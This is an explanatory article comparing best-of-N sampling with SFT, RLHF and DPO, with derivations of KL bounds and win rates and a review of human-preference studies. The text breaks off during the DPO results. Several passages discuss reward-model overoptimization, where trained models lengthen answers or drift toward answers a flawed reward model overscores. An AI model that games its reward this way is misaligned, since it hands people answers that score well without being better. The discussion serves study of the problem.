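# Best-of-N sampling compared with supervised finetuning, RLHF and DPO for steering language models toward human preferences

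## What are best-of-N sampling, supervised finetuning, RLHF and DPO?

Best-of-N sampling, supervised finetuning (SFT), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) are methods for getting a language model to give answers that people prefer. SFT, RLHF and DPO train the model further, changing its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Best-of-N sampling instead draws several answers to the same request without changing the weights, scores each answer with a second model, and returns the highest-scoring one.

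Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the origins of RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning. Developers often use several of the methods in sequence. For example, the model card for *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 405B*, a large open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists a DPO-trained model as the starting point for the final one. Anyone can also run best-of-N on a model already trained with SFT, RLHF or DPO.

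### Base models and reference models

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. If $x$ is the prompt and the answer $y$ consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole answer is the product

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

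For any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, and the answer a user sees is one draw from it. Papers on reinforcement learning call $\pi$ a "policy". The probability of any particular answer is tiny. For example, an answer of 25 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 3 in 100 million. The formulas below therefore use logarithms and ratios.

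A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* gives the usual amount as 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. Such a model continues text rather than answering questions. In an example from the introduction to the RLHF Book, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, is given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush's name, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note about the calendar for 2009. Given the same opening, Tülu 3 405B supplies Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

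Suppose the prompt is a creative request, such as "Write a two-sentence story about a lost glove." Web text contains plenty of school worksheets, so a base model might well continue with another exercise, such as "Write a two-sentence story about a broken umbrella." Other samples might be a teacher's comment on the exercise or a three-page story. Some would be two-sentence stories, and a few of those might be good. Steering the model means getting it to produce the good ones more often.

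The reference model is the model that a steering method starts from. Best-of-N draws its samples from this model, while RLHF and DPO keep the trained model close to a frozen copy of it. The reference model can be a base model, but in the research literature it has usually already had some finetuning.

### Preference pairs and reward models

To collect a preference pair, a developer shows an annotator one prompt with two answers and asks which is better. Suppose the two answers to the glove prompt are these:

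- **A:** "Someone had put the lost glove on a railing, where it waved at the traffic for a week. On Sunday there were two."
- **B:** "Tom lost his glove and was sad. Then he found it and was happy again."

If the annotator picks A, the record consists of the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ (A) and the rejected answer $y_l$ (B). The annotator has only judged A better than B, so A may still be wrong or bad. Researchers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*.

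Some annotation forms offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used eight points and no tie, then kept only which response was preferred for training. Developers prefer to collect pairs written by the model they are about to train, or a close relative, because models write differently. Lambert considers a contract of about $500,000 with a data vendor small, and many teams have another language model do the labelling instead. Human labels are also biased toward long answers, flattery and answers that open well. For stories and poems, they depend on taste too. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, Lambert shows students two models' short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better, a question with no correct answer.

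A set of pairs is not yet a score. To get from one to the other, most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

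If story A scores 2.0 and story B scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the model predicts that annotators will choose A about 82% of the time. Adding ten points to both scores would not change this prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

A reward model is a neural network that estimates $r$. The usual construction takes a language model, often one that has been through SFT, and replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number at the end of the answer. Training then adjusts the weights $\phi$ to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

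$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

With the scores above, the glove pair contributes a loss of 0.20. If the reward model had scored the stories the other way round, the loss would be 1.70, and the training step would raise A's score and lower B's much more. Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* that developers typically make only one pass through the pairs, since further passes tend to fit the quirks of particular examples.

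The Bradley-Terry model is convenient but makes fairly strong assumptions. It puts all answers to a prompt on one scale, so it cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). In its basic form, it also treats all annotators as sharing one set of preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, point out that real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring this can bias the fitted scores. This is a realistic concern for a request like the glove story, where one reader wants a joke and another wants melancholy.

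### Supervised finetuning

SFT needs prompts paired with answers worth imitating. For the glove prompt, someone writes a good two-sentence story, or a stronger language model does. Training then continues exactly as in pretraining, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Developers usually count only the tokens of the answer, so the model learns how to respond and not how to write prompts. Afterwards the finetuned model generates one answer per request, and a request for a two-sentence story nearly always yields one.

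Just after ChatGPT's release, supervised finetuning on around 10,000 good human-written examples could produce a leading model. Lambert now says about a million prompts are enough to get a model ready for RLHF, with other models generating most of the answers.

SFT raises the probability of story A, token by token, but doesn't use story B, so the model gets no signal that B is worse. SFT also needs someone to supply the good answer. Liu and colleagues observe that tone or creativity is hard to capture in a single correct response, though people can still compare two attempts. One variant of SFT trains on the preferred answers in existing preference pairs and discards the rejected ones. Another trains on answers that a reward model has picked from many samples.

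### RLHF

RLHF in its classic form has three stages. The developer runs SFT, then trains a reward model on preference pairs, then trains the SFT model further so that its answers score well. The last stage maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the model's own answers. The right-hand term penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model, here the SFT model. KL divergence measures this movement as the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over answers drawn from the new model, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

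The standard algorithm for this in early RLHF was proximal policy optimization (PPO). One round of it goes roughly as follows:

1. Draw prompts from a collection, and have the current model answer them.
2. Score each answer with the reward model, and subtract $\beta$ times the log-ratio between the current model and the reference model.
3. Change the weights so that answers with high net scores become more probable and answers with low ones less so, with a limit on how far a single update can go.
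4. Repeat with fresh answers from the updated model.

Suppose training has tripled the probability that the model gives story A. With $\beta = 0.1$, the deduction is $0.1 \times \log 3$, or about 0.11, so A's net score is 1.89 instead of 2.0. PPO also trains a value function, which estimates the expected score and makes the updates less noisy. A developer may therefore have to run four networks during training: the model being trained, the frozen reference, the reward model and the value function. Afterwards, only the trained model is needed, and it produces one answer per request.

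Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. How strongly it does so depends on $\beta$ in a way that the mathematics makes precise. The distribution that maximises the objective is

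$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Story A leads story B by 1.5 points. At $\beta = 1$ that lead multiplies the odds of A against B by about 4.5, at $\beta = 0.5$ by 20, and at $\beta = 0.1$ by more than three million. PPO only approximates this ideal distribution.

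### DPO

DPO starts from the same formula and reads it backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to one prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put what remains into the reward-model loss and obtained a loss for the language model itself. Write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, an answer's present probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss is then

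$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The ratio $\rho(y_w)$ measures how much more probable the preferred answer has become since training began, and $\rho(y_l)$ does the same for the rejected answer. The logarithm of each ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, acts as that answer's reward. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two rewards into a predicted probability that the annotator chose $y_w$. The negative logarithm of this probability is close to zero when the probability is near 1 and grows large as it approaches 0.

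On the glove pair, training begins with the model equal to the reference, so both log-ratios are zero, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If story A then becomes twice as probable and story B half as probable, the prediction with $\beta = 1$ rises to 80% and the loss falls to 0.22. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same shift raises the prediction only to 53%, so training keeps widening the gap between the two stories. A low $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from the reference, as in RLHF. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so it falls just as much if A's probability stays the same and B becomes four times less probable.

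The update also weights each pair by the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. For the glove pair at $\beta = 1$, the weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.2 after the shift, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks badly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without these weights.

DPO therefore needs preference pairs and a frozen reference model during training, but no separate reward model or value function. The trained model generates one answer per request. The equivalence with RLHF holds for the ideal optimum, but an important difference in real training runs is that PPO scores new answers from the model as it changes, while ordinary DPO trains only on the answers in a fixed dataset. Online DPO narrows that gap by sampling new pairs from the model during training and having a judge or a reward model label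 them.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N takes a reference model and a reward model as given, and does all its work when the request arrives:

1. Draw $N$ answers independently, $y_1, \dots, y_N \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$.
2. Score each with the reward model.
3. Return the one with the highest score, $\arg\max_i r(x, y_i)$.

With $N = 4$, the glove prompt might produce stories that score 0.5, 1.1, 2.0 and −0.3, and the user gets only the third. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the size of the winner's lead makes no difference. In the RLHF optimum, by contrast, an answer's probability relative to another's grows exponentially with the difference in their scores. Although best-of-N leaves the model's weights unchanged from one request to the next, the returned answers follow a new distribution, and its KL divergence from the reference model has an upper limit that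 depends only on $N$.

Best-of-N sampling is appealing because it needs no training of the language model and works with almost any model that can produce varied samples. However, it has to generate and score $N$ answers for each one it delivers. Lambert, in *Rejection Sampling*, says that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on a query, often rely on related techniques. He uses "rejection sampling" only for a procedure that then finetunes the model on the selected answers. Other writers use that term, or "reranking", for best-of-N itself, so a paper on "rejection sampling" may or may not have changed the model's weights.

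| Method | Data needed | Weights change? | Reward model in training? | Reward model at use? | Answers per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Prompts with example answers | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| RLHF with PPO | Preference pairs, plus prompts | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| DPO | Preference pairs | Yes | No (online DPO may use one) | No | 1 |
| Best-of-N | Preference pairs for the reward model, or a ready-made reward model | No | No training of the language model | Yes | N |

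### What papers mean by "base"

In the phrase "best-of-N from the base model", the base model has often already been finetuned. Rafailov and colleagues call their SFT model the "base reference policy", and their best-of-N baseline samples from it in the film-review and summarisation experiments. They had no ready SFT model for their dialogue experiment, so they finetuned the pretrained model Pythia-2.8B on the preferred answers from the preference data, then sampled up to 128 responses per prompt from the finetuned model. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, formally define best-of-N for a reference model that may come from either pretraining or finetuning.

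Best-of-N sampling has many more usable answers to choose from when it draws from an SFT model than from a base model. Suppose, for illustration, that one in twenty draws from a base model is a usable two-sentence story about a glove. Sixteen draws then have a 56% chance of containing at least one ($1 - 0.95^{16}$), and the reward model mostly just separates stories from other text, such as worksheets. If an SFT model produces a usable story nineteen times in twenty, sixteen draws contain about fifteen, and the reward model can select among them for quality. Reward models are also often initialized from SFT models and trained on pairs of SFT-model answers, so they have seen little text like a base model's stray output and may score it less reliably.

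Most published comparisons therefore test best-of-N against RLHF or DPO, with each applied to a model that has already been through SFT. These comparisons are a fair test of what each method adds to a finetuned model, but weak evidence about whether sampling alone could replace finetuning. A study that compares best-of-N from a base model with a fully finetuned model measures the effect of SFT together with the effects of the other methods.

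## How far does each method move a model from where it started?

In theory, best-of-N, RLHF and DPO each multiply the probability of each of the reference model's answers by a factor that rises with the answer's reward, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) uses this common form to compare the methods. The factor is a power of the answer's rank among the reference model's answers for best-of-N, and an exponential of the reward for RLHF and DPO. Supervised finetuning instead moves the model toward the distribution that produced the example answers, so the distance depends on the examples and has no general formula.

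Distances below are KL divergences from the reference model, in natural logarithms.

### The distribution that best-of-N samples from

Suppose that no two different answers have the same reward. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that one draw from the reference model scores no higher than answer $y$, and let $F^-(y)$ be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of $N$ draws scores no higher than $y$ exactly when all $N$ draws do, which happens with probability $F(y)^N$. Subtracting the probability that all $N$ score lower than $y$ leaves the probability that best-of-N returns $y$ itself:

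$$\pi_N(y \mid x) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N.$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove this formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. One of their examples is a toy model with three answers, whose probabilities from worst to best are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. With $N = 4$, best-of-N returns the worst answer with probability $0.3^4$, or 0.8%, the middle one with probability $0.9^4 - 0.3^4$, or 64.8%, and the best one the remaining 34.4% of the time.

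A real language model has a vast number of possible answers, each with a tiny probability. The formula then becomes, to a very close approximation,

$$\pi_N(y \mid x) \approx N\,F(y)^{N-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

With $N = 4$, best-of-$N$ sampling makes an answer at the top of the ranking four times as probable as before, one at the 90th percentile 2.9 times as probable, and one at the median half as probable. For any $N$, no answer becomes more than $N$ times as probable.

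The win rate against the reference model needs almost no calculation. Draw $N+1$ answers from the reference model, give $N$ of them to best-of-N, and let the last one stand for the reference model. Without ties, each of the $N+1$ is equally likely to have the highest score. The reference model's single answer is on top with probability $1/(N+1)$, so best-of-N wins with probability

$$\frac{N}{N+1}.$$

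This is 80% for $N = 4$ and 94% for $N = 16$, whatever the prompt and however the rewards are spread.

For the KL divergence, write $u = F(y)$ for an answer's rank. The rank of an ordinary draw is spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the rank of a best-of-N answer has density $N u^{N-1}$. The ratio of the two probabilities is also $N u^{N-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over best-of-N answers:

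$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The last step holds because the average of $\log u$ under this density is $-1/N$. The result is 0.64 for $N = 4$, 1.84 for $N = 16$ and 3.86 for $N = 128$. Each doubling of $N$ adds less than 0.7.

### Why repeated answers make the formula an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues proved that $\log N - (N-1)/N$ is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-N. Researchers had long treated it as exact, but its derivation assumes that samples practically never repeat. The paper's simplest counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers, good or bad, with equal probability. Best-of-N returns the bad one only if all $N$ draws are bad, so the good answer's probability rises from $1/2$ to $1 - 2^{-N}$. At $N = 4$, the true KL divergence is 0.46 and the formula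 gives 0.64. At $N = 16$, the values are 0.69 and 1.84. The true value can never exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, because no method can more than double a probability of one half. The formula keeps growing with $N$, even though further draws change nothing once the good answer has appeared among the samples.

The size of the error depends on how probable each answer is. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. With sixteen samples and no answer more probable than one in a million, that bound is about 0.0005, so the formula is accurate for a request like the story about a lost glove. It fails when the top-scoring answer is likely to appear several times among the samples. Beirami and colleagues sampled from Gemma 9B IT, a finetuned model from Google, and found that the formula was already loose at about 20 samples for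 the prompt "What is the capital of France?"

When answers repeat, $N/(N+1)$ is also an upper bound on the win rate, because a tie counts as half a win. In the two-answer example, the win rate cannot rise above 75%. According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), Youssef Mroueh later derived similar KL bounds without assuming a different reward for every answer. Because the KL formula is an upper bound, published plots of reward against KL that use it place best-of-N too far from the reference model, if anything, and understate how well it does at a given distance.

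### The optimum of the RLHF objective

The RLHF objective, average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, is highest for the distribution given in the previous section:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

To see why, solve this equation for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, and substitute the result into the objective. For any model $\pi$, the terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and leave

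$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The constant $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. Any other model falls short of that maximum by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) similarly shows that if a model stays within a KL limit and its average reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, then its KL divergence from the exponential optimum for that limit is at most $\epsilon/\beta$.

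DPO has the same optimum if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and the dataset has unlimited comparisons covering every answer. Under these conditions, the DPO loss is lowest when the predicted preference probabilities equal the true ones, so DPO's implied reward, $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, must equal the true reward, apart from a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. Solving for $\pi_\theta$ gives $\pi^*$ again. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that every reward function can be written in this form, up to such a constant, provided the reference model gives every answer nonzero probability.

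Sampling can approach the exponential optimum too. "Soft" best-of-N picks one of the $N$ samples with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Jiao and colleagues show that its output distribution converges to the RLHF optimum as $N$ grows, if the reward is accurate and bounded. Ordinary best-of-N instead converges to the single highest-scoring answer as $N$ grows. Another variant, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of samples. In a numerical comparison in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), its KL divergence was almost equal to that of the exponential optimum at the same average reward.

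### A worked example with normally distributed rewards

Suppose the rewards for the reference model's answers to a prompt are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from their average. Multiplying this bell curve by $e^{cz}$, where $z$ is the reward and $c = 1/\beta$, and rescaling it to have area 1 gives a bell curve of the same width centred on $c$. The average reward therefore rises by $c$, and the KL divergence is $c^2/2$.

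Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.64. The exponential optimum with the same KL has $c = \sqrt{2 \times 0.636} = 1.13$, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.89. The best of four draws from a normal distribution averages only 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the exponential optimum has the higher average reward, as it must. But it wins slightly fewer comparisons with the reference model, 79% against 80%. (The difference between two independent normal rewards is also normal, so the exponential optimum's win rate is $\Phi(c/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.) Both columns show a wider gap for $N = 16$.

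| Method | KL from reference | Average gain (standard deviations) | Win rate | Answers below the reference average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.80 | 6% |
| Exponential optimum | 0.64 | 1.13 | 0.79 | 13% |
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.94 | under 0.01% |
| Exponential optimum | 1.84 | 1.92 | 0.91 | 3% |

The last column explains the apparent contradiction. Best-of-4 returns a below-average answer only when all four draws are below average, which happens one time in sixteen. The exponential optimum shifts the whole bell curve to the right without narrowing it, so it produces more poor answers and more exceptional ones than best-of-4. About 8.5% of its answers score more than 2.5 standard deviations above the reference average, compared with 2.5% for best-of-4. Exceptional scores raise the average a good deal, but each counts as only one win when answers are compared.

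No method can gain more than 1.13 at this distance. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that with normal rewards of standard deviation $s$, a model at KL divergence $K$ can gain at most $s\sqrt{2K}$. They first bound the gain by $K/t + ts^2/2$ for every positive $t$, then choose the $t$ that minimizes this bound. The exponential optimum reaches the limit. Best-of-4 achieves 91% of the limit at its own KL divergence, and best-of-16 achieves 92% at its own.

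RLHF with a fixed $\beta$ changes the model most on prompts where the rewards differ most, while best-of-N makes an equal change on every prompt with enough distinct answers. In this example, RLHF's exponential optimum has a KL divergence of $s^2/2\beta^2$, where $s$ is now the spread of the rewards before any rescaling. With $\beta = 1$, the divergence is 0.13 on a prompt with a spread of 0.5 and 2 on a prompt with a spread of 2. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.64 on both.

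Yang and colleagues proved that best-of-N and the exponential optimum have nearly the same average reward for long answers when $N$ grows as the exponential of the KL budget. The proof makes two strong assumptions, that each token is independent of the tokens before it and that the reward is a sum of scores for single tokens. For a fixed KL budget per token, the required $N$ also grows exponentially with the length of the answer. In their example, with a vocabulary of three tokens and a KL divergence of 0.11 per token, a ten-token answer needs about three samples, and a 100-token answer would need about 60,000. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the analysis to Markov chains, in which a token's probability depends on recent tokens, and derives a formula for the remaining KL divergence per token between the two methods.

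### Best-of-N is nearly optimal for win rate

Gui and colleagues asked which distribution beats the reference model most often at a given KL divergence. An answer's chance of beating a random answer from the reference model is simply its rank, $F(y)$. The win rate is therefore the average rank, and maximising it under a KL penalty is the RLHF problem with rank in place of reward. By the derivation above, the solution multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{cF(y)}$ for some positive $c$. Its win rate $w$ and KL divergence are

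$$w = \frac{1}{1 - e^{-c}} - \frac{1}{c}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = cw - \log\frac{e^c - 1}{c}.$$

This optimum wins 80.4% of comparisons at the same KL divergence as best-of-4, which wins 80.0%. At best-of-16's KL divergence, the two win rates are within about 0.01 percentage points of each other. The gap is largest at $N = 2$, where it is still under one point. This is why Gui and colleagues call best-of-N "essentially optimal". The win rates are close because a high power of the rank behaves much like an exponential near the top of the ranking, where best-of-N picks most of its answers.

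The theorem assumes, above all, that people always prefer the answer with the higher reward. In practice a learned reward model ranks the answers, so the 94% for best-of-16 is the win rate by that model's scores, and people may prefer the selected answers much less often. Even with a perfect reward model, inconsistent annotators would lower the win rate. If they followed the Bradley-Terry model and the rewards had a standard deviation of 1, best-of-4 would win roughly 70% of comparisons instead of 80%.

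The theorem also assumes that rewards are continuous, so ties never occur. This is reasonable for open-ended requests but not for short factual questions. The theorem concerns only win rate. If the size of an improvement matters, for example because one superb story is worth several that are slightly better than usual, average reward is a more sensible goal, and the exponential optimum achieves a higher average reward. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that win rate is the wrong measure when rewards have an absolute scale, but they consider it natural for rewards learned only from pairwise choices.

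### Why trained models may fall short of their optimum

For a given reward model, best-of-N samples exactly from the distribution derived above. RLHF and DPO have to find weights that approximate their target distributions, and training is not guaranteed to succeed.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared PPO with best-of-N in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and found that PPO needed far more KL divergence for a comparable effect. Best-of-N's KL divergence grows with the logarithm of $N$. In their PPO runs without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step changed a model that earlier steps had already changed. Some of those changes have nothing to do with the reward, so they increase the KL divergence without improving the answers. Lambert also describes PPO's KL divergence as much higher than best-of-N's, and notes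 that researchers watch for very large values as a sign of a bug or a broken model.

An experiment by Rafailov and colleagues separates this problem from errors in the reward model. They trained GPT-2 Large, a small model even in 2023, to write positive film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, so they could measure both reward and KL divergence directly in 22 training runs with various methods and settings. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, although both methods have the same objective. PPO stayed behind even when it trained on the classifier's own score, so errors in the reward model don't explain the gap. They suggest that PPO's updates can be very noisy without a good estimate of $\log Z(x)$, and that the value function used to estimate it is hard to train. Because the result comes from DPO's inventors and covers one simple task, it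 is better evidence that PPO can miss its optimum than that it usually misses by this much.

DPO's optimum matches that of RLHF only with unlimited data, but a real dataset contains only a few answers to each prompt. Training can reduce the loss by making both the preferred and the rejected answer less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability has to go to answers outside the dataset, which the annotators never judged. Gui and colleagues observed this with IPO, a method similar to DPO, where much of the probability went to very long answers.

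Training can, however, move a model further from where it started than best-of-N practically can. Rafailov and colleagues set KL targets from 3 to 12 for their PPO runs. Best-of-N reaches a KL divergence of 3 with about 54 samples, but would need more than 400,000 to reach 12.

### Why equal KL need not mean equal change in behaviour

Gao and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods have optimised a model. It measures all changes in probability, whether or not they affect quality. Suppose 53% of the reference model's stories about a lost glove take place at night, and a filter discards the rest. The filtered model has a KL divergence of 0.64 from the reference model, the same as best-of-4. If the time of day doesn't affect quality, the filtered model wins only 50% of comparisons with the reference model. A filter that keeps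 the best-scoring 53% of stories has the same KL divergence but wins 74%, by a formula that Beirami and colleagues derive for such thresholds, while best-of-4 wins 80%.

Length is the best-documented real case of a change that KL divergence can miss. Gui and colleagues finetuned Pythia-2.8B on dialogue and on summarisation, then trained it further with DPO, IPO and their own method, which imitates best-of-8. At comparable win rates, some DPO and IPO models gave answers nearly twice as long as before. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect this, partly because researchers can only sample a small number of the possible answers. A tight KL budget does not prevent the problem either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), DPO-type models with smaller budgets relied more on simple features such as length.

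KL divergence can also stay small when a model's rare behaviour changes enormously. Suppose a trained model gives a bizarre answer to one request in a hundred, while the reference model would give it once in a billion. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is only 0.15. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence four times as large, but could raise that answer's probability to four in a billion at most. The exponential optimum has no such fixed limit. In the example with normal rewards, at the same KL divergence as best-of-4, it makes an answer four standard deviations above average about 48 times as probable. This is useful if the answer's score is right, but dangerous if the reward model has made a mistake.

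## Whose answers do people prefer in direct comparisons?

People have usually preferred answers from best-of-N, PPO and DPO to answers from SFT alone, though by modest margins. The ranking among those three methods has not been consistent. If a reward model ranked answers exactly as people do, best-of-64 would beat a single answer from its reference model 98% of the time, by the formula in the previous section. In the best-known human test, it won 68% of comparisons.

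Some experiments compare two methods' answers directly. Others compare each method's answers with the same third set, such as human-written summaries, and report its win rate against that set. In the second design, a method that scores 61% does better than one that scores 57%, but that doesn't mean its answers would be preferred to the other method's 61% of the time.

### Summaries and web answers with human judges

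*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020, OpenAI) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Annotators compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. They preferred the summaries of a PPO model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, and those of an SFT model ten times as large 43% of the time. A PPO model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still, partly because it wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered its preference rate by about five percentage points, to about 65%.

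PPO benefited from more human labor as well as a better algorithm. Its reward model used thousands of hours of annotators' work, and the team could not afford a comparable amount of high-quality written summaries for SFT. With more of these summaries, the SFT model might have closed some of the gap.

The team used best-of-N to compare scoring rules. They drew N summaries, kept the one a given rule scored highest, and asked annotators to judge it. One rule was ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Selecting by ROUGE stopped helping at a smaller N than selecting with a reward model, and at a much lower win rate. This is unsurprising, since ROUGE matched annotators' preferences on only about 57% of pairs of SFT summaries, compared with 50% for random guessing.

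*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) compared best-of-N with PPO using the same reward model. The system was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web through a text browser and wrote answers with references. The questions came from ELI5, a forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team first trained a 175-billion-parameter SFT model to imitate people using the browser, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons. They used the reward model to select the best of 64 answers from the SFT model and, separately, to train the SFT model further with PPO.

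Human judges preferred the best-of-64 answers to the SFT model's single answers 68% of the time, and the PPO model's answers to the SFT model's 58% of the time. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, these figures imply that best-of-64 would beat PPO in about 61% of direct comparisons. Running best-of-64 on the PPO model did little better than running it on the SFT model. Judges also preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the people who had supplied the demonstrations 56% of the time.

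Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-N won, and some of them limit how far the result generalises:

- Sixty-four attempts use far more computation per question than one.
- Each attempt could visit different websites, so the reward model could choose with hindsight among different research trips. A model that writes a story from a prompt gets no such benefit.
- The reward model had learned mostly from answers by SFT models and best-of-N, so it may have been less reliable on the PPO model's answers.
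- PPO has settings to tune and best-of-N has almost none, so a poorly tuned PPO run could lose for that reason alone.

A second reward model, trained on separate data, predicted people's preferences well for best-of-N answers but less well after PPO training. This fits the third explanation. The SFT baseline mattered too. Choosing its number of training passes and its sampling temperature carefully closed much of the gap that the team had first seen between SFT and PPO. (Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable next token.)

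### DPO against PPO and best-of-128

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on the same Reddit summaries and on a dialogue dataset from Anthropic. For the summaries, they started from an SFT version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and used GPT-4 to compare each method's output with human-written summaries. DPO won 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best temperature. DPO's best win rate was also higher than best-of-N's. Further SFT on only the preferred answers did not significantly improve the model.

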